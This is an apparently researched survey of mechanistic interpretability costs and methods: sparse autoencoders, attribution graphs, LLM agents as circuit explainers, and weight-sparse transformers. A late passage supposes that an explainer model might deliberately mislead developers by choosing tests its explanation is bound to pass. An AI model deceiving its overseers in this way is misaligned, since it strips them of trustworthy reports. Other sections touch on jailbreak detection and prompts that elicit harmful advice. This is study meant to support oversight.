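
They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates based on how errors typically behave. ARC, which funded the project, has a similar goal for its 432-parameter network. Such an estimate could take much less computation than a proof, but it could be wrong if the errors reinforce each other on a few unusual inputs.

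## Feature dictionaries and attribution graphs in large language models

A guarantee about a circuit is of limited use if nobody can describe what the circuit's parts do. Many researchers therefore first build a dictionary of features, then look for circuits made of those features instead of neurons and attention heads. This approach has produced some of the most detailed accounts of how a commercial chatbot arrives at particular answers. Researchers use most of the computation to build the dictionary and spend most of their own time interpreting the results.

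### Training a sparse autoencoder

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 language models. Each autoencoder takes the list of activations at one place in the model, *x*, and computes

*f* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) and *x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂.

The list *f* has one entry per feature, giving how active that feature is. The function σ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. *W*₂ is the dictionary itself, with one direction for each feature, and *x̂* is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild *x* from the active features. Training adjusts the weights, biases and thresholds to minimise

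‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in *f*).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. Researchers choose λ and the size of the dictionary, which ranged from about 16,000 to a million features in Gemma Scope.

Suppose the activations are two numbers, (3, 4), and λ is 10. The dictionary has a "French" feature with direction (1, 0) and a "recipe" feature with direction (0, 1). A larger dictionary can also include a "French recipe" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8).

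| Active features | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "French" at 3, "recipe" at 4 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| "recipe" at 4 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| "French recipe" at 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The autoencoder does best with the small dictionary by leaving out "French" and accepting the error. With the larger one, it does best by using the combined feature, even if the language model handles nationality and cooking separately. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for the Gemma 3 models, notes that researchers have seen this happen in toy models and lists it as an open problem for real ones.

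### From features to an attribution graph

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place, but a circuit also needs connections. Researchers therefore often use a transcoder, which takes the input to a layer's neurons and predicts their output using a few features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a "cross-layer" transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can add to the neurons' output at that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer *n* is

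*ŷ*ₙ = sum of *W*ₖ→ₙ *a*ₖ over layers *k* = 1 to *n*,

where *a*ₖ lists the activations of the features that read from layer *k*. The training objective again adds a penalty to the squared error:

λ × sum over features of tanh(*c* × activation × size of the feature's output weights).

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty is a smooth approximation to counting active features.

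The cross-layer design makes explanations shorter. When the team gave a research model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features passing the signal along. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. But if the original model does pass the signal along in steps, the shorter explanation hides this.

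Once trained, the transcoder can stand in for the model's neurons. In an 18-layer research model, this replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of a set of test prompts that left out the easiest predictions. To study one prompt, the team adds back whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the output matches exactly, and holds the attention patterns fixed at their original values. The direct influence of one feature on another is then

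influence of *s* on *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*.

An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences for one input. It contains the words of the prompt, the active features, the likely outputs, and "error nodes" for the corrections the team added back.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a dictionary of 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether it worked out the state first or had memorised the answer.

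1. Software runs the prompt and records the active features. Ameisen and colleagues report an average of 235 per token for the largest Haiku dictionary, which would make about 2,350 for a ten-token prompt.
2. The software traces influences backwards from the answer, using about one backward pass per active feature. It then removes the less important parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of connections by a factor of 500.
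3. Researchers read examples of text that activate each remaining feature and label it. One of the Texas features, for instance, responds to text about law and government in Texas.
4. They group related features by hand into "supernodes", such as "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".
5. They follow the connections between groups. "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "say a capital" both lead to "say Austin". There is also a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.
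6. They test the explanation by changing the features in the original model.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland | The model answers "Sacramento" |

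The last result is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce "Sacramento". However, the tests are coarse. The team suppressed features by pushing them to a negative multiple of their usual value, which is stronger than switching them off. Ameisen and colleagues add that they typically change whole groups of features at once and use whichever layer gives the largest effect, while a graph's predictions are much finer.

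### What a dictionary costs

Google DeepMind (2024) reports that Gemma Scope took more than 20 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, and about 15 percent of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models under study.

The project also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, or 22 million gigabytes. At one place in the 9-billion-parameter model, each token produces roughly 3,500 numbers of four bytes each, so 8 billion tokens take up about 100 tebibytes. The model has three such places in each of its 42 layers. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days would still usually cost at most a tenth as much as generating them again.

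Gemma Scope 2 was larger, requiring about 110 petabytes of storage and the training of over a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The five Gemma 3 models it covers together have about 44 billion parameters, so the tools have more than 20 times as many parameters as the models they are used to study. Much of this is duplication, since the release includes several dictionaries for the same place in a model.

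The computation needed to train cross-layer transcoders grows quickly with model depth because they need a set of output weights for every pair of layers that a feature can connect. A 17-layer model needs 153 sets rather than one per layer, and a 60-layer model needs 1,830. McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation by skipping inactive features and by starting from dictionaries they had already trained for single layers. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders covering every layer for only the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

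Ameisen and colleagues estimated the computation for cross-layer transcoders on two Gemma 2 models.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Time on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 hours |
| 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 hours |

The larger model has 4.5 times as many parameters, but its transcoder needs 18 times as much computation. At a hypothetical price of $3 an hour, the smaller model's transcoder would cost about $600 and the larger model's about $11,500. A company that trains language models can easily afford this, although the estimates leave out failed runs, storage and engineers' pay.

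### What a graph costs to read

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that reading the attribution graph for one prompt takes "a few hours of human effort", even when the prompt is only tens of words long. If each graph took three hours, a thousand prompts would take 3,000 hours, or 1.5 person-years of 2,000 hours each. At the $250,000 per person-year that Shah assumed in 2020, the work would cost $375,000, more than 30 times the hypothetical price of training the larger transcoder.

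Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every prompt took three hours, including the unsuccessful ones, each satisfying explanation would take 12 hours. Each graph also explains the choice of only one token, so at three hours per graph, explaining every token of a 500-token answer would take 1,500 hours.

Researchers can save time by removing more of the graph, but the remaining graph explains less. Ameisen and colleagues measured this trade-off on a prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym. Their completeness score measures how much the graph accounts for the input to the important nodes.

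| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 (the default setting) | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

Labelling features by reading examples of text is also error-prone. For addition, the team could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found numerous mistakes in their labels. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Most features concern subjects that nobody can check this thoroughly.

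Two features with similar labels can also have different effects. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both responded to the word "green" when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing, because its main connections were to features for the numerical colour codes used in programming. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar features and asked which feature in each group affected the answer. The labels were a poor guide even with more information. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, Claude scored 0.46 when shown only examples of text and 0.36 when also shown the features' connections and the words they promote.

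### What the graphs leave out

The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model. This error goes into the graph's error nodes, which nobody can interpret or trace further back. When the team gave Haiku a scrambled request for password-stealing software, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work because people who want to misuse a model often write unusual prompts.

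The graphs show what information an attention head carried but not why it attended where it did. In one example, the model reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally" and later has to predict the word after a second "Aunt". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but omits the step of matching the second "Aunt" to the first. Researchers could already explain that step in much smaller models. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also omits how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer.

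Explaining attention requires considering pairs of features, one from each of two positions. If 235 features are active at each position, each head has about 55,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a July 2025 method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these interactions to attribution graphs, so the graphs no longer leave attention patterns wholly unexplained.

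An inactive feature can matter as much as an active one. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph normally shows only active features. The team found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented name Michael Batkin. Without a hypothesis to test, a researcher would have to search tens of millions of inactive features.

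The features depend on the size of the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became narrower as the dictionary grew. A smaller dictionary would give more general features but capture less of the computation. Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones so that general and specific features can coexist.

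Training also starts from random weights, so the features can change with the random seed. Barez and colleagues list this among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. *Gemma Scope 2* includes some dictionaries that differ only in their seed, which lets researchers check whether a feature reappears. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines instability in whole sets of features, using dictionaries for models from GPT-2 small to the largest Gemma 3. If a feature appears with only one seed, an explanation that relies on it may reflect the dictionary more than the model. Checking this requires training at least one more dictionary.

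### Google DeepMind's negative results

An imperfect dictionary could still be worth building if it helped with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They compared features with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. The training set had 4,046 prompts. The hardest test used prompts from different sources and new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request.

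| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect, including on the new jailbreaks |
| One feature | Could not fit even the training examples |
| About 20 features | Did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | Significantly worse than on the original activations for new kinds of prompt |

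The last result suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. Training it further on conversations closed only about half of the gap between the features and the ordinary probe.

The features did help the team find flaws in their data, such as a difference in punctuation between the harmful and harmless prompts. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on this sort of task with simpler methods. Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing several failed applications besides their own. They thought that if the technique were a big advance, it should be easier to find uses where it beat simpler methods.

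Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the experiment showed. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not beat an ordinary probe, because there was no strong reason to expect that using few features would make a detector work better on new prompts. He thought interpretability was more likely to help when people cannot collect examples that isolate the thing they want to remove. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had taken a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender and removed the features related to gender, without needing examples labelled by gender. Marks acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words also worked well on that task.

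The DeepMind result is strong evidence against training a dictionary to detect something people can already label, but weaker evidence about attribution graphs, which are meant to reveal steps nobody has thought to label. One of the DeepMind researchers liked the graphs for generating hypotheses, but said it was still unclear whether they were better for this than methods that don't require much work up front, such as questioning the model.

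### Reuse and cheaper dictionaries

The main economic argument for dictionaries is that researchers can reuse them. The 3,844 hours of chip time for the larger Gemma transcoder come to about four hours per prompt when spread over 1,000 prompts, and about two minutes per prompt over 100,000. Other teams can reuse dictionaries too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs of publicly available models and a website for exploring them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used published dictionaries from several groups for models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

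A dictionary fits only the model it was trained on, so a developer that releases new models every few months has to keep paying for new dictionaries. Some of the work can be reused, however, as Smith and colleagues found that adapting a dictionary from a base model to its chat version worked about as well as training a new one.

Other projects make each dictionary more efficient. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for cross-layer transcoders, can compress data by up to 3.6 times, with a 12.5 percent error. At that ratio, Gemma Scope 2's 110 petabytes would shrink to about 31. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adjusts how many features are active in each layer of a transcoder, instead of giving every layer the same number. Some of the computation and storage may be avoidable, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise", which fits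 Cammarata's view that dictionaries are unnecessary.

More efficient training does little to reduce the hours of reading that each new prompt requires. The June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* addresses this by averaging activations over a whole conversation turn before extracting features. For a 500-token answer with 100 active features per token, a researcher would examine 100 activations instead of 50,000. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active per-token features concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the most active feature from the averaged activations concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

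The averaging loses detail. Given only a list of features, a language model picked the right conversation turn out of ten 95 percent of the time with ordinary features and 74 percent of the time with averaged ones. But it preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77 percent of the time. Averaged features are probably more useful for deciding which conversations to examine more closely than for tracing how a model chose a particular word.

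## Language-model agents as circuit explainers

Software can find a circuit in minutes, but a person may need hours to work out what its parts do. Researchers have started giving this work to language-model agents, which are language models that can run code and use the results to decide what to do next. An agent examines a component, proposes what it does, designs and runs an experiment to test the idea, and revises the idea if the result contradicts it. Circuit searches such as MechRL stop before this step. The agent usually produces a description in English rather than a program like those MIPS extracts.

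### Describing one neuron at a time

The approach grew out of the OpenAI project that Cammarata started. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 read text that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and write a short description of what the neuron responded to. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and had it predict, on a scale from 0 to 10, how active the neuron would be on each token of some text. The score was essentially

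score = correlation between predicted and actual activations,

so a perfect description scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. OpenAI reported scores of at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3 percent. (Cammarata's figure of 1.7 percent uses a more generous measure.) Most descriptions scored poorly.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each neuron fired on all text about the concept in its explanation and on no other text, and whether the neuron played any causal role in how the model handled that concept. Even the explanations to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described showed little or no causal effect.

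The research organisation Transluce improved the descriptions mainly by generating more of them. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) sampled 25 candidates for each neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling helps because the candidates' scores vary so much. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while "word fragments 'ab', 'stab', 'LAB'" and so on scored 0.86. On 100 random neurons, the chosen descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for those written by a human expert who could also see scores and revise. But the expert tried only about three descriptions per neuron, and both averages come mostly from text that activates the neuron strongly.

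In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) added experiments to test proposed descriptions of features. For each description, their agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, measures the activations, and uses the failures to revise the description. One description, "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", missed that the text was in French, so the agent changed it to describe informal French in the same contexts.

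They ranked each original description against up to four revisions on seven measures. A revision came first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. If all five descriptions were equally good, one of the four revisions would still come first 80 percent of the time, so these win rates do not show that revision usually helps, though the French example shows that it can.

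### A benchmark with known answers

A description of one neuron leaves out how the neuron works with the rest of a circuit. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole circuits, using 84 small transformers whose algorithms were known. Earlier researchers had compiled each transformer from a RASP program, then retrained it to make its weights more natural while each part kept its function. The tasks include counting, sorting and matching. The circuits have about two components each on average and ten at most, and Khan and colleagues wrote reference descriptions for all 163 components.

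The agent receives the network, a list of the components in the circuit, five examples of inputs and outputs, and some code for common experiments, but it isn't told what the task is. For each component, it proposes up to three hypotheses, with up to five attempts at running code in each stage. It then describes the component and assigns it to one of five categories. Finally, it describes the task that the whole circuit performs.

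In one task, the network reports what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "c, x, a", the outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. In general, the output at position *t* is

(number of "x"s in the first *t* letters) / *t*.

The agent found that a block of neurons in the first layer gave very different outputs for "x" and for other letters, and proposed that the block detects "x". It tested this by swapping the block's output between "x" and another letter, which shifted the result by 97 to 99 percent of the expected amount. It was only partly right about the second component, an attention head. It correctly reported that the head computes the running fraction, but wrongly added that the head attends more to positions with an "x". The head attends equally to every position up to the current one, which makes its output an average.

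Two language models graded the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. On a sample, these grades agreed well with human grades. The agent's results depended on the model it was built on.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the right category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
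| Tasks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because calling every block of neurons a "mapper" and every attention head an "aggregator", the most common category for each, would be right 64 percent of the time without examining the network. The description scores are more informative, and the best is only 0.59.

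### Where the agents went wrong

The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted what they had observed, but they were worse at testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half of its code failed, often because it mixed up array dimensions or misused a library. Claude's code usually ran, but its experiments were less decisive. A typical weak experiment switches off an attention head and checks whether the output changes. A change shows that the head matters, but many descriptions of the head would predict the same result.

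If the agent runs out of attempts, it keeps its last hypothesis as a tentative explanation, so some of the final descriptions have no experimental support. Stronger models released since then probably make fewer coding errors, but that alone would not fix how the agent chooses experiments.

Khan and colleagues also ran the agent without any testing, so that its first hypothesis became its answer. The share of tasks it described correctly fell from 83 to 69 percent with Gemini and from 63 to 60 percent with GPT-5.4, so most of the correct answers did not depend on a causal test. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It described as many tasks correctly as their own agent did with the same model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 of the tasks. In four others, it worked out the task from the examples without loading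 the network, which is program induction in Casper's terms.

The researchers then tried a circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, that adds three numbers. Human graders judged descriptions of ten components.

| Model behind the agent | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best descriptions on the benchmark but by far the worst here, because it often mistook components that merely correlated with the answer for ones that produced it. Testing led Claude to revise its explanation of one attention head. It first proposed that the head was the main carrier of the third number, but removing the head had no effect. It then proposed that the head was a backup, removed it together with two others that carry the same number, and found that accuracy fell further. Ten components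 are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's drop from best to worst is a reason not to assume that success on small artificial circuits will carry over.

### From neurons to readable circuits

Circuits in language models often have many more parts than these. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for a singular or plural verb. They did this without a sparse autoencoder, but 200 neurons are still too many for most people to follow one by one.

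The same team automated the next step in *ADAG* (2026). For each neuron, software calculates which words in the prompt drive it and which next words it promotes. The software groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models describe each group. On eight groups from the circuit that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, the automatic descriptions predicted which prompt words drive the neurons about as well as a human expert's descriptions did (0.77 against 0.78), and predicted the promoted words better (0.81 against 0.65). The software again had an advantage, because it chose the best of 20 attempts using the same score that was used in the comparison.

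Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method in which GPT-5 mini described each feature in an attribution graph and then sorted the descriptions into groups. In 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". Changing the activity of these groups changed the probability of the right answer in the expected direction. But the researchers knew which step to look for, and on arithmetic the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found. The method also leaves out how features influence one another, so it groups a graph's features without explaining how the computation proceeds.

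### Labels that sound right

A fluent description can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that gets Llama to give harmful medical advice to someone who has lost track of their pills. The prompt worked 28 percent of the time. They then switched off or doubled the activity of five groups of neurons and measured how the share of harmful answers changed.

| Automatic label | Switched off | Doubled |
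|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |

The first label fits its group's effect, since the model gave more harmful advice with that group switched off. The "medication safety deflection" group should also prevent harm, judging by its label, but switching it off eliminated the harmful answers. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" made harmful answers more common, the opposite of what its label implies. Arora and colleagues think the last group mostly handles following instructions in general, which its name doesn't indicate.

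The labels may accurately describe the words that drive each group and the *first* word of the model's reply, but the table counts whole replies. Someone who relied on the labels to make the model safer might have switched off the wrong neurons.

Defenders of automatic labels can reply that the labels are starting points and that interventions exposed these problems quickly. That is a good reply where a test is available, but the test has to match the labels' intended use, and the descriptions here had been scored on something else.

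### Remembering the answer

An agent can also describe a circuit correctly because it has read about it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits from published studies. Without running any experiments, Claude listed specific heads and their roles in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. For a circuit it did not seem to remember, it could guess a plausible algorithm from the task alone.

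To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result.

The agent's accuracy dropped sharply once α exceeded 0.7, so it was using the evidence, because an agent that only recited the paper would do equally well at any α. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean either that the agent filled the gaps from memory or that it could still see the real pattern through the noise.

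Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the indirect-object circuits out of their benchmark, and the study behind their Llama example appeared after the models' reported training cutoffs. These precautions do not prevent informed guessing, and once a new circuit is published, its description may end up in later models' training data.

Published answers can also be wrong. According to the published account, one head in Pythia-160M attends to the previous word, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous word received the most attention in only 42 percent of them. Grading the agent against the published account would count its disagreement as a mistake.

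### How much labour agents save

Studies that report both the price of an automatic explanation and the time a person needs show a very large difference in cost. The last column values a person's time at Shah's figure of $250,000 a year, or $125 an hour.

| Explanation | Automatic cost | Human time | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron (Choi and colleagues) | $0.046 | 3.6 minutes | $7.50 |
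| One attribution graph (Patel and colleagues) | $0.05 to $0.60 | 1 to 2 hours | $125 to $250 |
| One benchmark circuit (Khan and colleagues) | $0.40 to $1.76 | Not reported | – |

Describing all 458,752 neurons in the Llama model cost about $21,000. A person spending 3.6 minutes on each neuron would need 27,500 hours, at a cost of $3.4 million. Explaining the benchmark circuits cost between 21 and 91 cents per component, with Gemini at the low end and Claude at the high end. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe the extra cost of repeated testing as manageable.

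Cheap explanations make it practical to search a large set of graphs for interesting ones. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of ordinary Wikipedia sentences. This would cost about $50 at 5 cents each, whereas annotating them by hand would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours. A language model picked out the ten that seemed most interesting, and the researchers read those and found two worth reporting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model being studied completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the prompt had not mentioned water.

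Agents remove most of the labour of writing explanations, but not the labour of checking them. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each neuron's description, reviewing the whole Llama model would take 76,000 hours, nearly three times as long as writing the descriptions by hand. Errors also accumulate within a circuit. If each description has an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all the descriptions in a 100-neuron circuit are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

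One answer is to check a random sample of the descriptions. Reviewing 400 estimates the error rate to within about 5 percentage points, however large the model is, so human labour could stay constant as models grow. That would meet the goal of the commenter who wanted labour to grow more slowly than any power of a network's size. But a sample estimates how many descriptions are wrong without finding most of them. If 5 percent of the Llama descriptions were wrong, there would be about 23,000 errors, and the sample would probably miss the one that mattered.

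Another answer is to automate the checking. Choi and colleagues spent only a quarter of their budget on scoring, but their scores do not test causes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* proposes a causal test that needs no expert. The test swaps the weights of two attention heads, which should barely affect the output if the heads do the same job. Testing every pair on 40 examples, with separate swaps for the weights that direct attention and the weights that copy information, takes about 12,000 forward passes for 18 heads and 161,000 for 64. This checks whether an agent has grouped the right heads together, but not whether the agent's description of the group is true.

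### Using one model to explain another

Filan's 2020 proposal ruled out interpretation by machine learning systems that nobody had verified. If developers use one advanced model to decide whether another is safe, they need a reason to trust the first. It might deliberately mislead them or overlook the same things as the model it is examining.

The agent that Khan and colleagues built proposes the explanation, designs the test, writes the code and decides whether the result supports the explanation. The usual argument for accepting explanations from an untrusted source is that only the test has to be trusted, since a person or an ordinary program can rerun an intervention and check the prediction. But a dishonest agent could choose tests that its explanation was bound to pass. Reviewers might not notice, because even for honest agents the two human graders agreed only modestly about which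 experiments were sound. Having someone else choose the tests would be safer, but choosing good tests has proved the hardest part to automate.

Developers could instead use a smaller model they have more reason to trust. This looks feasible for describing single neurons, since Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that slightly outperformed their version of GPT-4o mini. But they trained it on descriptions written by GPT-4o mini, so it could have inherited that model's faults. For circuits, the smallest model in the benchmark described only a quarter of the tasks correctly.

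Using models from different developers would make it harder for one model to mislead people unnoticed. A simple version of this is to take the lower of two models' grades. The protection is weaker when the models have learned from the same sources. For example, Claude and GPT-5 could both recall the published indirect-object circuit, so their agreement about it would not count as two independent findings.

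## Training networks with few connections so that circuits are smaller

Agents reduce the work of describing a network but leave it as tangled as before. Developers could instead put more resources into training a network that is easier to analyse. Filan hoped in 2020 that modular networks would offer this trade-off. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the same trade-off with small language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by making nearly all of the weights zero.

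In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to every number, or channel, in the residual stream, so a model with 2,048 channels has 4,096 weights per neuron. If only one weight in a thousand is non-zero, the average neuron has about four connections, which makes it hard to spread one concept over many channels.

### Removing weights, then pruning

The team trained the models, which have a design similar to GPT-2's, on Python code, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept shrank gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero could become nonzero again if a later step made it large enough to keep.

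To find circuits, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue some code. They gave every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes a residual channel) an on/off switch, and trained the switches to minimise

task loss + *c* × (number of nodes switched on),

where *c* sets how much each extra node counts against the circuit. A node that is off keeps its average value from the training data. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. Tuning this search took 256 pruning runs for each task and model, or 5,120 runs to cover all 20 tasks in one model.

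The team measured a circuit's size by the number of non-zero weights between its nodes. They compared a sparse model with a dense model that was equally good at predicting code, and pruned both to the same task loss. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the intact model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

Part of the 16-fold difference comes from the team counting connections rather than nodes. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense model has 100 connections between them, even if most do nothing useful. To avoid this, Drori (2026) counted nodes in a replication on children's stories, reported in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

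### Nine connections that close a quotation mark

A Python string must close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. One of the sparse models handles this with 12 nodes and nine connections.

| Connections | From | To | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two channels of the opening token's starting list | Two neurons in the first layer | One neuron detects double quotes and the other detects single quotes |
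| 2 | Both neurons | Channel 985 | Positive for either kind of quote |
| 2 | Both neurons | Channel 460 | Positive for a double quote, negative for a single one |
| 1 | Channel 985 | The key of a later attention head | Makes the head attend to the opening quote |
| 1 | Channel 460 | The same head's value | Gives the head the type of quote to copy |
| 1 | The head's value | Channel 83 at the end of the string | Tells the model which closing quote to predict |

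In `print('hello`, the token containing the opening quote makes channel 985 positive and channel 460 negative. At the end of the string, the attention head attends to the opening quote rather than "hello" and copies the quote's type, so the model predicts a single quote. The head's query is the same at every position and needs no connection.

The two neurons, the key and the value have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including these nine. Gao and colleagues think a researcher could therefore have found the circuit by reading the weights, without choosing a task first. They are less hopeful about another circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string and whose main parts have 100 connections.

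A third circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a high average indicates a nested list. The average depends on length as well as the number of brackets, so two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same value as one among 20. The team predicted that the unpruned model would therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The successful prediction is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's score on its own task, because the pruning had not used these failures.

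The team spent roughly a researcher-day interpreting each of the three circuits, which it had picked because they looked simple. This included removing unnecessary nodes that the software had left in.

### What the extra training buys

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights do not form such blocks. On an H100, the units that multiply blocks do about 16 times as much arithmetic per second as the rest of the chip.

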